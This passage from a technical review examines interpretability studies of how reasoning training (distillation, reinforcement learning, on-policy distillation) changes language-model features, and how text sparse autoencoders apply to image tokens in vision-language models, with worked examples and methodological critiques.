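| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% | 13% |
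| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 23% |

Venhoff and colleagues also tested the hybrid on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on another set of competition problems. Averaged over all three sets, the hybrid recovered about 76 percent of the gap for the four ORZ models but only about 8 percent for the four models distilled from R1. They now conclude that base models can already carry out the steps that reinforcement learning trains a model to use, while distillation also changes the steps themselves.

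The first version, from October 2025, made the claim about reasoning models in general and reported that the hybrid recovered up to 91 percent of the gap while steering 12 percent of tokens. The revision completely changed the figures for some pairs. For the Llama pair on GSM8K, recovery fell from 56 percent to −3 percent, meaning that steering made the base model slightly worse. Ward and colleagues studied the same pair, so both groups now find it hard to steer the base Llama into reasoning like its distilled version.

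The base models' scores also changed between versions. Qwen2.5-32B solved 92.6 percent of GSM8K in the first version and about 69.5 percent in the second. Since the model is the same, most of the difference presumably comes from how Venhoff and colleagues ran and graded it. For instance, a base model might exceed the 2,048-token limit or never state a clear answer. If steering corrects such problems, the hybrid scores higher without reasoning any better, and the recovered share is too high.

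### What the reasoning model contributes to the hybrid

Venhoff and colleagues removed parts of the hybrid one at a time for ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B. The full hybrid recovered about 77 percent of the gap for both, averaged over GSM8K and MATH-500. With the vector of a randomly chosen category, recovery fell to between 20 and 28 percent. With random directions of the same length, both hybrids did worse than the unsteered base model. Steering at random positions also made the 1.5B hybrid worse than its base model, while the 32B hybrid still recovered 28 percent.

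These controls show that the vectors, categories and positions all matter. But they can't show which model does the reasoning, because all three depend on the reasoning model.

Suppose the base model writes 7 × 8 = 54, and the reasoning model's activations then indicate that a checking step is needed. With the checking vector applied, the base model recomputes the product and corrects it. The base model does the arithmetic but relies on the reasoning model to detect the error. The phrase "thinking models learn when" includes this ability to detect errors, which is much of what makes someone good at reasoning.

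One of Venhoff and colleagues' examples has this ambiguity. The problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if |ax² + bx + c| is at most 1 whenever x is between 0 and 1. The base model alone gives a wrong answer. The hybrid makes a first estimate, rejects it as too low, tries more values and reaches the correct answer, 17. The example doesn't show which model's information led the hybrid to reject its first estimate, which is the crucial step.

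Venhoff and colleagues reply that a few vectors applied to a few tokens can't carry enough information to dictate the answers. That is probably true of a complete solution, but a final answer requires much less information. In a hypothetical 500-token solution with 30 steered tokens and 15 categories, the choice of positions and categories could carry up to about 280 bits, while a three-digit answer takes about 10. There is no sign that the vectors encode answers this way, but the small share of steered tokens doesn't rule out substantial help.

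The vectors may also contain some information from the reasoning model, because they are trained to fit its sentences. But the amount is limited. A steering vector adds the same direction every time its category comes up, so the base model's own layers still have to produce a check that fits the particular problem. The failure with Llama also supports Venhoff and colleagues. If fitted vectors could import any skill, the same fitting procedure should have given the base model the distilled model's ability, but it gave almost none of it.

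Even so, steering results need the usual caution, because a vector optimised to produce a certain output may use a mechanism that the base model never uses by itself. This could be why Venhoff and colleagues can steer some base models into reasoning steps, while Ward and colleagues' vectors, which are plain averages and not optimised, had no such effect on Llama.

A better test would leave out the reasoning model. It would fit the vectors to the base model's own occasional correct solutions and use a probe on the base model's activations to determine when to apply them. If this still closed most of the gap, the base model would have supplied both the steps and enough information to time them. Otherwise, the earlier success would have depended on what the reasoning model detected or wrote.

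### Internal states that last for several sentences

Harrasse and colleagues compare how activations develop over a whole solution. They study three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-14B) with the versions distilled from R1, as well as Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B. Each model writes its own solutions to problems from four benchmarks. They record the activation at the last token of every sentence and use a trained encoder to compress it into a short vector z. They then model the sequence of sentences as a switching dynamical system:

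z_next = A_s z + b_s + noise

Here s is the hidden state the model is in at that sentence. Each state has its own matrix A_s and offset b_s, which determine how the activations move. From one sentence to the next, the model stays in its state or switches to another with fixed probabilities. If the probability of staying is 0.9, a state lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 sentences on average, and at 0.7 it lasts about three.

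The states partly match recognisable stages of a solution. For the 1.5B Qwen model, one state covered 78 percent of the sentences that a language model had labelled as handling uncertainty and 68 percent of those labelled as self-checking. Harrasse and colleagues then compared the fitted systems before and after reasoning training:

| Pair | States in use | Share of sentences that keep the previous state | Distance from uniform switching |
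|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen 32B / QwQ | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

Persistence barely changed in two of the four pairs, despite the paper's title. The last column measures how far the switching probabilities are from all being equal. Harrasse and colleagues call it the most consistent result and describe it as a more differentiated pattern of transitions. If staying in the same state is the only option more likely than chance, this distance is p − 1/K, where p is the probability of staying and K is the number of states. For Qwen 1.5B, that gives 0.78 − 1/2.6 = 0.40 for the base model and 0.79 − 1/5.3 = 0.60 for the reasoning model. The formula comes within 0.02 of every value in the column, so the column adds very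 little to the other two.

A version with the number of states fixed at five supports the paper's title better. The distilled models stayed in their states longer than the base models in all 12 combinations of model pair and benchmark. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because on the GSM8K problems that both 14B models solved, the average state still lasted 2.9 sentences in the base model and 8.7 in the distilled one. When Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each solution, the states became shorter, and the fitted system predicted the next activation worse than a single linear rule did. The results therefore depend on the order of the sentences, not just on the collection of activations.

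Another of their experiments fits this pattern less well. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 of R1's traces and fitted the states at intervals during training. More states came into use early on, but the probability of staying in a state fell. They suggest that persistence may need longer or more thorough training.

The bigger problem is that each model wrote its own text. A distilled model may write ten sentences checking a result that a base model states in one. Its activations would look like "checking" for ten sentences even if both networks process the same sentence in the same way. The controls for accuracy and sentence order don't address this, because the solutions still differ in content.

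To test whether the states affect performance, Harrasse and colleagues steered two of the base models towards the reasoning models' dynamics. Every 20 tokens, they found the reasoning model's state closest to the current activation, looked up the most likely next state, and pushed the activation in the direction that next state's rule would move it. They used only problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, and counted a problem as solved if any of eight steered attempts succeeded. The 1.5B Qwen model solved 60 percent of these problems on GSM8K, 24 percent on MATH-500 and 22 percent on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. Llama solved between 28 and 46 percent, depending on the benchmark.

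Harrasse and colleagues compare these figures with a baseline of zero, which is misleading because they chose the problems for having a score of zero. A model that solves a problem in 10 percent of attempts has a 43 percent chance of failing eight times in a row, and a 57 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight attempts without steering. Some of the apparent gain must therefore come from chance. The comparison needs eight new unsteered attempts per problem, and eight more with a random push of the same size as the steering, since Ward and colleagues found that noise alone can change how a model reasons.

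### Renamed actions in QwQ-32B

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) also follows activations over long solutions, but it compares the reasoning model and its base model on the same text. The text comes from Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking them. In the "mystery" version, the rules stay the same but the words change, so that picking up a block might become "attack" and stacking it "overcome". The reasoning model, QwQ-32B, solved 96 percent of the ordinary puzzles and 35 percent of those with this set of names. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, solved 21 percent of the ordinary puzzles and none of the renamed ones.

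Kharlapenko and colleagues made 14 further sets of names. They left out a set of random strings because QwQ recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld. QwQ did worst, at 5 percent, when the actions were plant, harvest, nurture and prune, which belong together in a different activity. It did best, at 48 percent, with whisper, banish, entangle and unmask. A coherent alternative meaning seems to make it harder for the model to learn what the words mean in the puzzle.

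To see how the model represents an action, they averaged its activations on the action's name over a short stretch of the solution, then subtracted the mean over all four actions:

r̃(attack) = r(attack) − average of r over the four actions

The vectors for the same action under different names became more similar as the solution went on. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, roughly when QwQ typically stopped examining single actions and began to combine them into plans. By then, the vectors for "attack" and its equivalents in the other sets of names were much more alike. They had also come to resemble the vectors for "pick up" in late parts of ordinary Blocksworld solutions.

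The similarity between the vectors for different actions became negative over the same period. Kharlapenko and colleagues take this as a sign that the model actively tells the actions apart, but some of the negative similarity comes from subtracting the mean, which forces the four vectors to sum to zero. If the vector for "attack" moves in one direction, the other three must on balance move in the opposite direction.

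They also tested whether the new representations help the model solve puzzles, by mixing vectors from late in successful solutions into the activations between tokens 1,500 and 2,500 of other solutions. The best condition, which used vectors averaged over all the sets of names at layer 20, raised accuracy by only 1.8 points. Three of the eight conditions reached p < 0.05, but none would after a standard correction for running eight tests. For the original set of names, accuracy rose by up to 11 points, but only at the layer that happened to work best. In exploratory runs, vectors assigned to the wrong actions also helped at layer 30 and beyond. Removing the new representations reduced accuracy by 2.9 points more than removing mismatched ones. The new representations probably have a causal effect, but it is far too weak to explain why QwQ solves these puzzles and ordinary models mostly don't.

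When QwQ's base model read QwQ's solutions, its representations of the renamed actions converged in much the same way, but slightly more slowly. Kharlapenko and colleagues found a similar small lag between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance. They conclude that language models in general adapt their representations to the context, and that a reasoning model differs in producing enough text for this to happen. They also tried steering the base model with vectors from QwQ's solutions, but saw no noticeable improvement because the base model broke down when continuing such long texts.

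### Reading the same text and writing a new one

Kharlapenko and colleagues had the base and reasoning models read the same text, and found that the base model adapts almost as the reasoning model does. Harrasse and colleagues let each model write its own text, and found that reasoning training reorganises a model's internal dynamics. These findings seem to contradict each other, but the two groups measured different things.

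Ward and colleagues found the same split. When both Llama models read the same traces, similar directions marked the passages before backtracking, but when the models wrote, the direction led to backtracking only in the distilled model. So far, the evidence fits a fairly simple account in which the two models represent a given text similarly but continue it differently. Because a model reads everything it has written, a small difference in how it continues can grow over a long solution. For example, once a model has written "let me check this another way", its next few sentences will be about checking, and its activations will reflect that.

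Researchers could test this account by fitting Harrasse and colleagues' states to both models while the models read identical solutions, with the same number of states for each model. If the reasoning model still stays in its states longer, training has changed how the network processes text. If the difference disappears, the longer stays came mostly from the text the reasoning model wrote. Both models could also read solutions written by the base model, since Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that their base model adapted more slowly partly because QwQ's text was unnatural to it.

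Harrasse and colleagues' results suggest a good deal of continuity between base and reasoning models. They used the system fitted to each model to predict the other model's activations. Systems fitted to base models predicted the reasoning models' activations 25 percent less well than the reasoning models' own systems did. In the other direction, the drop was 17 percent. They infer that reasoning training develops structure already present in the base model rather than creating all of it from scratch.

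Even when representations stay similar, training can change how a model responds to a direction the base model already had. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, the same vector at layer 10 led to different text in the two models, so the later layers must respond to it differently. A comparison of dictionaries at layer 10 could miss this difference entirely. The change in the weights may be small. Venhoff and colleagues cite an experiment in which rank-1 adapters, which add the simplest possible correction to each weight matrix, recovered 73 to 90 percent of reasoning performance.

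The experiments that use identical text also cover very few features. Kharlapenko and colleagues studied the actions and conditions of one puzzle, and base models were already known to learn what a word means from its context. A feature for "this step is wrong" would bear more directly on the dispute, because the hybrid may rely on the reasoning model to detect wrong steps. One could insert errors into solutions, run both models on them, and compare how well a probe on each model detects the errors. If the base model's probe did just as well, the reasoning model's advantage would lie in acting on errors rather than detecting them.

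## What supervised training, reinforcement learning and distillation do to features

Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid worked far better for models trained with reinforcement learning than for distilled ones, so a finding about one kind of reasoning model may not hold for another.

### Three kinds of training

In supervised finetuning, which produced DeepSeek's distilled models, a model learns to predict each token of solutions that someone else wrote, usually a stronger model. In reinforcement learning on checked answers, the model writes its own solutions, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two losses roughly as

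supervised: −log p(y | x), where someone else wrote y

reinforcement: −A(y) log p(y | x), where the model wrote y

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to solution y for problem x, and A(y) is how many standard deviations the reward of y is above or below the average for the model's attempts at the same problem. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.7 for the correct attempts and −0.6 for the wrong ones. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, using only solutions that the model itself wrote.

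In on-policy distillation, the student also writes its own solutions, but a teacher model judges every token. At each position, the loss is

Σ q log(q/p)

where q is the student's probability for a possible next token and p is the teacher's. If the student gives "Wait" 0.4 and "So" 0.6, and the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the loss is 0.4 × log 2 + 0.6 × log 0.75 = 0.10. Training then lowers the student's probability of writing "Wait".

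### How far the activations move

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised training and reinforcement learning on the same 47,000 maths problems. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base with reinforcement learning and two with supervised training on correct solutions from Qwen3-32B. One of these two copies learned from solutions written with Qwen3-32B's thinking mode on, and the other from solutions written with it off. All three copies improved at maths. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, the average score rose from 45.7 to 53.2 with reinforcement learning but fell to 21.1 and 29.0 with supervised training.

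The shift in activations is the distance between their average positions before and after training. Each average position is calculated by taking the mean along each layer's first two principal components, then averaging over all layers. For example, if the average position moves from (10, 4) to (13, 8), the shift is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

| Training of Qwen3-14B-Base | Shift on maths | Shift on other reasoning | Shift on non-reasoning tasks |
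|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, thinking off | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
| Supervised, thinking on | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |

Reinforcement learning shifted the activations least, but the size of the shift doesn't reliably indicate how much ability a model has lost. On the non-reasoning tasks, the copy trained on solutions with thinking shifted about as far as the reinforcement-trained copy but did far worse. The copy trained on solutions without thinking shifted three times as far and did slightly better than the copy trained on solutions with thinking. The measure tracks only an average position along two directions, and opposite movements in different layers can cancel, so it can't show which features changed.

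The models' outputs showed the same contrast. On MATH-500, the KL divergence (the quantity in the distillation loss above) between the copy's next-token predictions and the base model's was 0.084 for the reinforcement-trained copy and 0.372 for the supervised copy without thinking.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that this divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets, whichever method trained it. Across dozens of training settings for each method, models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than supervised ones at the same level of new skill. But when the supervised training used solutions from a model trained with reinforcement learning, the resulting model forgot no more than one trained with reinforcement learning directly. The difference may therefore come mostly from how far the training solutions are from what the model would have written itself.

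### One crosscoder for three models

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the individual latents behind this contrast. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the problem set from Huan and colleagues, producing a supervised and a reinforcement-trained version of each model. For each family, they then trained one crosscoder on the middle layer of the base model and both trained versions, using 200 million tokens each of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces and general text.

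A joint crosscoder avoids having to match latents between two separate ones. The model attribution score extends the relative decoder norm (one model's share of a latent's total direction length) to three models:

MAS(supervised) = L_S / (L_B + L_S + L_R)

L_B, L_S and L_R are the lengths of the latent's directions in the base, supervised and reinforcement-trained models. Shi and colleagues measure each length by adding up the absolute values of the direction's entries. A latent with lengths 1, 8 and 1 has scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so it belongs mainly to the supervised model. With lengths 2, 2 and 2, each score is 1/3 and the latent is shared. With lengths 0, 3 and 3, the scores are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which would suggest a feature that both kinds of training added.

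In both families, many latents had high scores for the supervised model, and far fewer did for the reinforcement-trained one. Crosscoders that paired each trained version with the base model showed the same pattern, as did a repeat with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In every comparison, most latents were shared.

Shi and colleagues also trained crosscoders on checkpoints saved during training and listed the 50 latents most specific to the trained model at each one. The lists for supervised training overlapped heavily, while those for reinforcement learning had almost nothing in common until near the end. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning keeps reorganising the model's features. Measurement error could explain the result more simply. If nearly all latents have a share close to one half, tiny errors decide which 50 rank highest, and the list would change even if the model didn't.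 The lists also came from separate crosscoders, whose latents need not correspond.

### On-policy distillation with a BatchTopK crosscoder

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used the same score but replaced the sparsity penalty with the BatchTopK rule, because the penalty can make shared latents look specific to one model. It also corrected the score for differences in model width. The student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. For each of three teachers, the study trained a crosscoder on the student before distillation, the student after distillation and the teacher. A model "dominates" a latent if its score is above 0.5.

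| Teacher | Difference from the student | Student's average accuracy | Latents the teacher dominates | Frequently used latents whose firing rate changed by less than 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | reinforcement learning | 41.6% → 56.6% | 0 | 98.2% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | size and reinforcement learning | 41.6% → 49.4% | 42 | 99.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | size | 41.6% → 43.5% | 30 | 99.4% |

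The distilled student dominated no latents in any of the three crosscoders. This alone doesn't rule out that the student picked up a feature from its teacher, because a latent with scores of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 has no dominant model. But the student's scores had the same distribution before and after distillation, and that distribution would have changed if many latents had gone from 0 to 0.5.

The JustRL result is the most informative, because accuracy rose by 15 points without any sign of a new latent. The evidence that teachers don't pass on their own features is weaker. The student learned least from the two teachers that had such features, and the examples given include latents for religious texts, place names and the dates of web posts, which training on maths problems would be unlikely to pass on.

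Yu and colleagues developed the swap readout to measure how the student's use of its latents changed. A crosscoder computes one strength per latent from all the models' activations together, so that strength can't be used to tell which model made the latent fire. Feeding in one version of the student alone is unreliable, because the versions before and after training are so alike that crosscoder training determines only the sum of their encoder weights and leaves the difference close to its random starting value. Suppose the student's activation along some direction is 10 both before and after training, and the encoder weights for the two versions are 0.3 and 0.5. Together the versions give the right strength, 3 + 5 = 8, but separately they give 3 and 5, as if training had strengthened the latent. The swap readout puts the same version into both student slots and keeps the teacher's activation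 fixed, which in this example gives 8 both before and after training.

With this readout, every latent that fired at least ten times in one version also fired in the other. The changes were small overall, but at a typical token about one in ten active latents differed. With the JustRL teacher, some of the largest changes were in latents for words that steer a solution. One for "Wait" fired 35 percent less often after distillation, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42 percent more often. Both rates moved towards the teacher's. All versions read the same text, so these changes don't come from the student writing differently.

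The crosscoders could still have missed a new feature. Distillation changes the student's activations by 7 to 12 percent of their length, or at most about 1.4 percent in squared length. The crosscoders leave roughly 18 percent of the student's variance unexplained, so the whole change could lie in the part they don't explain. Like the crosscoders of Shi and colleagues, they also cover only one middle layer, so neither study would detect the kind of change in later layers that Ward and colleagues' results point to.

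### Whether the sparsity penalty created the supervised latents

Shi and colleagues trained their crosscoders with the kind of penalty that produced mostly false chat-only latents in Gemma. They used it for both supervised and reinforcement-trained models, so the penalty can't have created the contrast between them by itself, but it could have exaggerated the difference. Suppose a feature contributes 0.3 units in the base model and 1 unit after supervised training, so that the trained model's true share is 0.77. A penalty that shortens each direction by 0.25 leaves lengths of 0.05 and 0.75, which raises the share to 0.94. The feature now looks new, although training only strengthened it. If reinforcement learning had raised the same feature from 0.3 to 0.35, its share after the penalty would be 0.67, and it would not look new.

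One detail of the April results fits this explanation. In the pairwise comparisons, supervised training produced latents specific to the base model as well as latents specific to the trained one. Shi and colleagues interpret the base-specific latents as old features that the model abandoned, but splitting a shared feature into two latents would produce the same pattern.

This objection doesn't seem to apply to the finding about reinforcement learning. JustRL, a version of Yu and colleagues' student model trained with reinforcement learning, dominated no latents in a crosscoder without the penalty.

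The closest check on supervised training is another experiment by Yu and colleagues. Before distilling Qwen3-1.7B-Base from a reinforcement-trained 4B teacher, they gave it a short supervised warm-up on the teacher's correct solutions. Using a BatchTopK crosscoder, they found no latents specific to the warmed-up student. They attribute the difference from the April result to the solutions, which came from the same teacher as the later distillation rather than from a separate, stronger model. That may be right, but the warm-up was also much lighter, with 704 examples and a low-rank update to the weights, while Shi and colleagues drew on 47,000 problems and retrained all the weights.

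The April comparison is also confounded by the learning rate, which was 50 times higher for supervised training than for reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues also found, without relying on crosscoders, that supervised training changes a model more, but their measurements can't distinguish a new feature from a stronger old one. So supervised training probably does change a model more than reinforcement learning, but it remains doubtful that it creates many new features.

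One check that needs little compute would be to apply latent scaling to the existing crosscoders. A fuller test would be to train one copy of the base model on Qwen3-32B's solutions and another on solutions from the reinforcement-trained version, with the same learning rate and number of examples, and then use a BatchTopK crosscoder to compare them. If the source of the text matters most, as Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest, only the first copy should have many latents of its own.

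### Latents tied to generalisation

Reinforcement learning on maths also improved the Qwen models on several tests of science and common sense. To find latents behind this, Shi and colleagues collected the questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-trained model got right. For each latent, they computed

score = average over these questions of (strength in the trained model − strength in the base model)

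at the last token. They kept latents that scored at least 20 percent of the highest score on all five tests, which left 50 latents for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. They then set these latents to zero in the trained model, or fixed them at a high value in the base model, and asked the same questions again.

| Intervention | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | HeadQA | SciQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
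| Qwen3-4B: right answers lost by zeroing | 46.2% | 43.9% | 21.2% | 14.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B: wrong answers corrected by amplifying | 36.3% | 36.0% | 21.2% | 38.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: right answers lost by zeroing | 21.9% | 24.4% | 23.8% | 44.4% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: wrong answers corrected by amplifying | 12.5% | 24.4% | 14.3% | 55.6% | 40.0% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that these latents control generalisation, and that the base model already has the knowledge but doesn't use it. Both effects are hard to interpret because of the choice of questions. The trained model starts at 100 percent on them and the base model at zero, so changing answers can only lower the first score and raise the second. Random guessing would get 25 percent of four-option questions right, and several of the gains are no higher than that. The problem is worse for PIQA, one of two further tests they used,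 because its questions have only two options, so any changed answer in the base model counts as a correction. Zeroing and amplifying the same number of random latents would show how much of the effect is specific to these 50 or 16.

The selection may also have gone wrong at an earlier step, because Shi and colleagues measured each model's strengths through its own part of the encoder. Yu and colleagues found this method unreliable for similar models. In their crosscoders, it agreed with the swap readout on only about a third of active latents. If the encoder weights for two nearly identical models differ by chance, the same latents will tend to score highly on every test. This could explain some of the overlap between tests, which Shi and colleagues take as evidence of a general mechanism.

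The latents might also affect something simpler than generalisation, such as answer formatting. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1 percent on CommonsenseQA, about the same as guessing among five options, so it may have had trouble with the answer format. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes a similar confound, in which the difference between high- and low-reward solutions mostly reflected whether the solution was complete.

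### Whether training-specific latents cause the new behaviour

Shi and colleagues counted the latents specific to the supervised models but didn't test what those latents do. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a latent in a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained with reinforcement learning to call external tools. They used a crosscoder with separate latents reserved for the original and trained models. Amplifying one latent reserved for the trained model raised that model's rate of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts.

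The effect is large, but an ordinary crosscoder reached 70 points with 33 latents, so the reserved latent isn't the only way to produce it. Without steering, the trained model chose the correct tool only 19 percent of the time, which is odd for a model trained to do this. The 200-token limit may have cut some replies short, in which case the latent could have helped by making the model call a tool sooner.

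In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied supervised training by editing weights instead of activations. They trained three small students on solutions from a series of teachers, each a weighted average of a reasoning model and a model that gives short answers. Each student's weight update had 16 main directions per module, and updates learned from teachers that still wrote out their thinking had five to eight of these directions in common. Removing the shared directions cut words such as "wait" to between 0.2 and 10 percent of their former rate, and the students then wrote short, complete solutions.

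The shared directions clearly matter for this style of writing, although random directions that made up the same share of the update often had nearly as strong an effect. Little evidence suggests that the shared directions carry any skill. Most of the trained students solved fewer problems than the untrained ones, and adding the directions to a student that gives short answers made it write the style's words but seldom finish a solution. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple classifier how learning the style of correct examples can by itself damage what a model already knew. Some latents specific to supervised models might also represent the teacher's style.

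Yu and colleagues also tested whether changes in shared latents can improve a model. Their warm-up raised the student's accuracy after distillation from 17.6 to 22.0 percent. They computed how the warm-up had changed the latents at each token and added that change to a student distilled without the warm-up. Using a slightly different way of sampling answers, they found that this raised accuracy from 18.6 to 21.3 percent, and that subtracting the change from the warmed-up student lowered its accuracy from 21.9 to 19.2 percent. Assigning the same changes to the wrong latents produced neither effect. With only 100 problems, the margins of error are wide. The intervention needs the warmed-up student to process the text at every step, so part of the improvement may come from what that student computes about the problem, as in Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid.

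## Image and text inside language models that read images

Reasoning training changes what a language model writes, but the model's input is still text. A vision-language model must also process vectors that come from an image and don't correspond to any word. It could reuse its text features for this or develop new ones.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers found early evidence that some features respond to both text and images. They had trained SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet on text alone, but some latents, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, also responded to images, as Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Line of Sight*. Such examples show that some features are shared, but not how common sharing is or at which layers it begins.

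### From an image to a row of tokens

Most open vision-language models have an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector for each. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with 14-pixel patches becomes 16 × 16 = 256 vectors. The encoder is often CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions.

CLIP's vectors have 1,024 entries, while Gemma 2 2B needs 2,304. In the simplest design, the projector is one matrix W and an offset b:

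e = Wv + b

Here v is the encoder's vector for a patch and e is the resulting image token. The language model receives the sequence e₁, …, e₂₅₆, t₁, t₂, …, where the t's are the tokens of the user's question. The LLaVA family uses this linear layer. *MMNeuron* (2024) contrasts it with the Q-Former in InstructBLIP, which extracts image features according to the instruction.

In an ordinary language model, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. When the image comes before the question, the question's tokens can therefore use information from the image tokens, but not the reverse.

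*Multi-modal Auto-regressive Modeling via Visual Words* (2024) suggests that images and words share a space from the first layer, though only in a weak sense. A vision-language model kept most of its performance when its image tokens were replaced with mixtures of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a model's input. The sharing is weak because a vocabulary contains far more embeddings than each embedding has entries, so a mixture of enough words can reproduce almost any vector. A text SAE is a harder test because it can use only a few latents at a time.

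### Text SAEs on image tokens

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) built a model for this test. They connected CLIP to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and trained only the linear projector, first on 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 examples of instructions about images. Gemma's weights stayed frozen, so the existing text SAEs still applied to it. Overall, the model performed about as well as an early 7B LLaVA model whose developers had also finetuned the language model.

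At every layer, Venhoff and colleagues ran the activations at the image tokens through the text SAE and measured three things:

- the squared reconstruction error, ‖h − SAE(h)‖², averaged over the image tokens
- the share of the dictionary's latents that were active
- the matching rate, which is how often GPT-4o judged that the label of at least one of the three strongest latents clearly matched something in the image

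They removed latents that fire on more than 5 percent of images or more than 0.5 percent of the original text data, then chose the three strongest of those that remained. For comparison, they wrote a version of each example that gave the information from the image in words.

In early layers, image tokens had a high error and activated many latents, and the latents' labels seldom matched the image. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens are poorly aligned with the language model's features in early layers and fully mapped onto them by layer 18.

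The error measure isn't divided by the size of the activation, so a longer activation can have a larger error even when its relative error is smaller. Suppose an SAE reconstructs an image activation of (30, 40) as (27, 36), and a text activation of (3, 4) as (0, 4). The squared error is 25 for the image activation and 9 for the text activation, but these are 1 percent and 36 percent of their squared lengths. If image tokens have unusually long activations in early layers, that could explain part of the early mismatch. The matching rate doesn't depend on the reconstruction error in this way, so it is better evidence that meaningful text latents become active in later layers.

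Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tried text SAEs on PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model built on Gemma 2. For each image, they summed each latent's activation over all tokens and recorded whether the total exceeded 1. A simple classifier used these binary values to sort photographs of everyday objects, Indian dishes and flowers. The researchers report that the method remained effective but call the investigation preliminary.

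The test shows that the text latents retain information about the image, but they could do so without meaning the same thing for images and text. A latent that detects legal language in text might happen to fire on roses and not tulips, and a classifier trained on labelled photographs could still use it. Training the classifier on written descriptions of flowers and testing it on photographs would be a much better way to check for shared meaning.

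### Llama and a projector that fits the dictionary

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the layer-by-layer test with three frozen language models and three image encoders. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, image tokens again aligned with the text SAEs only in late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they never aligned. The error stayed high at every layer, many latents remained active, and the matching rate stayed low. The Llama and Gemma SAEs come from different suites, which could explain some of the contrast. Even so, late alignment isn't a general property of vision-language models.

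Kravets and colleagues then changed how the projector learns. Besides the usual loss for predicting text, they penalised it whenever the text SAEs reconstructed the image tokens badly:

loss = prediction loss + average of ‖SAE(h) − h‖² over image tokens and the first five layers

With this loss, image tokens matched the text dictionary from the first layer in every language model, including Llama. The low reconstruction error is expected, because the projector was trained to reduce it. But the matching rate also rose, roughly threefold for Gemma 2 2B with the DINOv2 encoder, even though the loss does not reward correct labels.

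The matching rate is weak evidence of where in the image a latent fires. For latents whose labels named an object in the image, Kravets and colleagues checked whether the token with the strongest activation lay inside the object's bounding box. With Gemma 2 2B, it did in 93 percent of cases for DINOv2, 70 percent for I-JEPA and 20 percent for CLIP. A "cat" latent in a CLIP-based model may therefore fire most strongly on a patch of wall and still count as a match in the test Venhoff and colleagues used.

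The best evidence for shared features comes from steering. Kravets and colleagues took 100 photographs and edited only the image tokens that covered a chosen object. They either subtracted the text direction for that object or added the text direction for a different object. A language model scored each resulting description 2 if the edit worked without invented details, 1 if it worked but added some, and 0 if it failed. The average scores for Gemma 2 2B were as follows.

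| Image encoder | Removal, ordinary projector | Removal, extra loss | Replacement, ordinary projector | Replacement, extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
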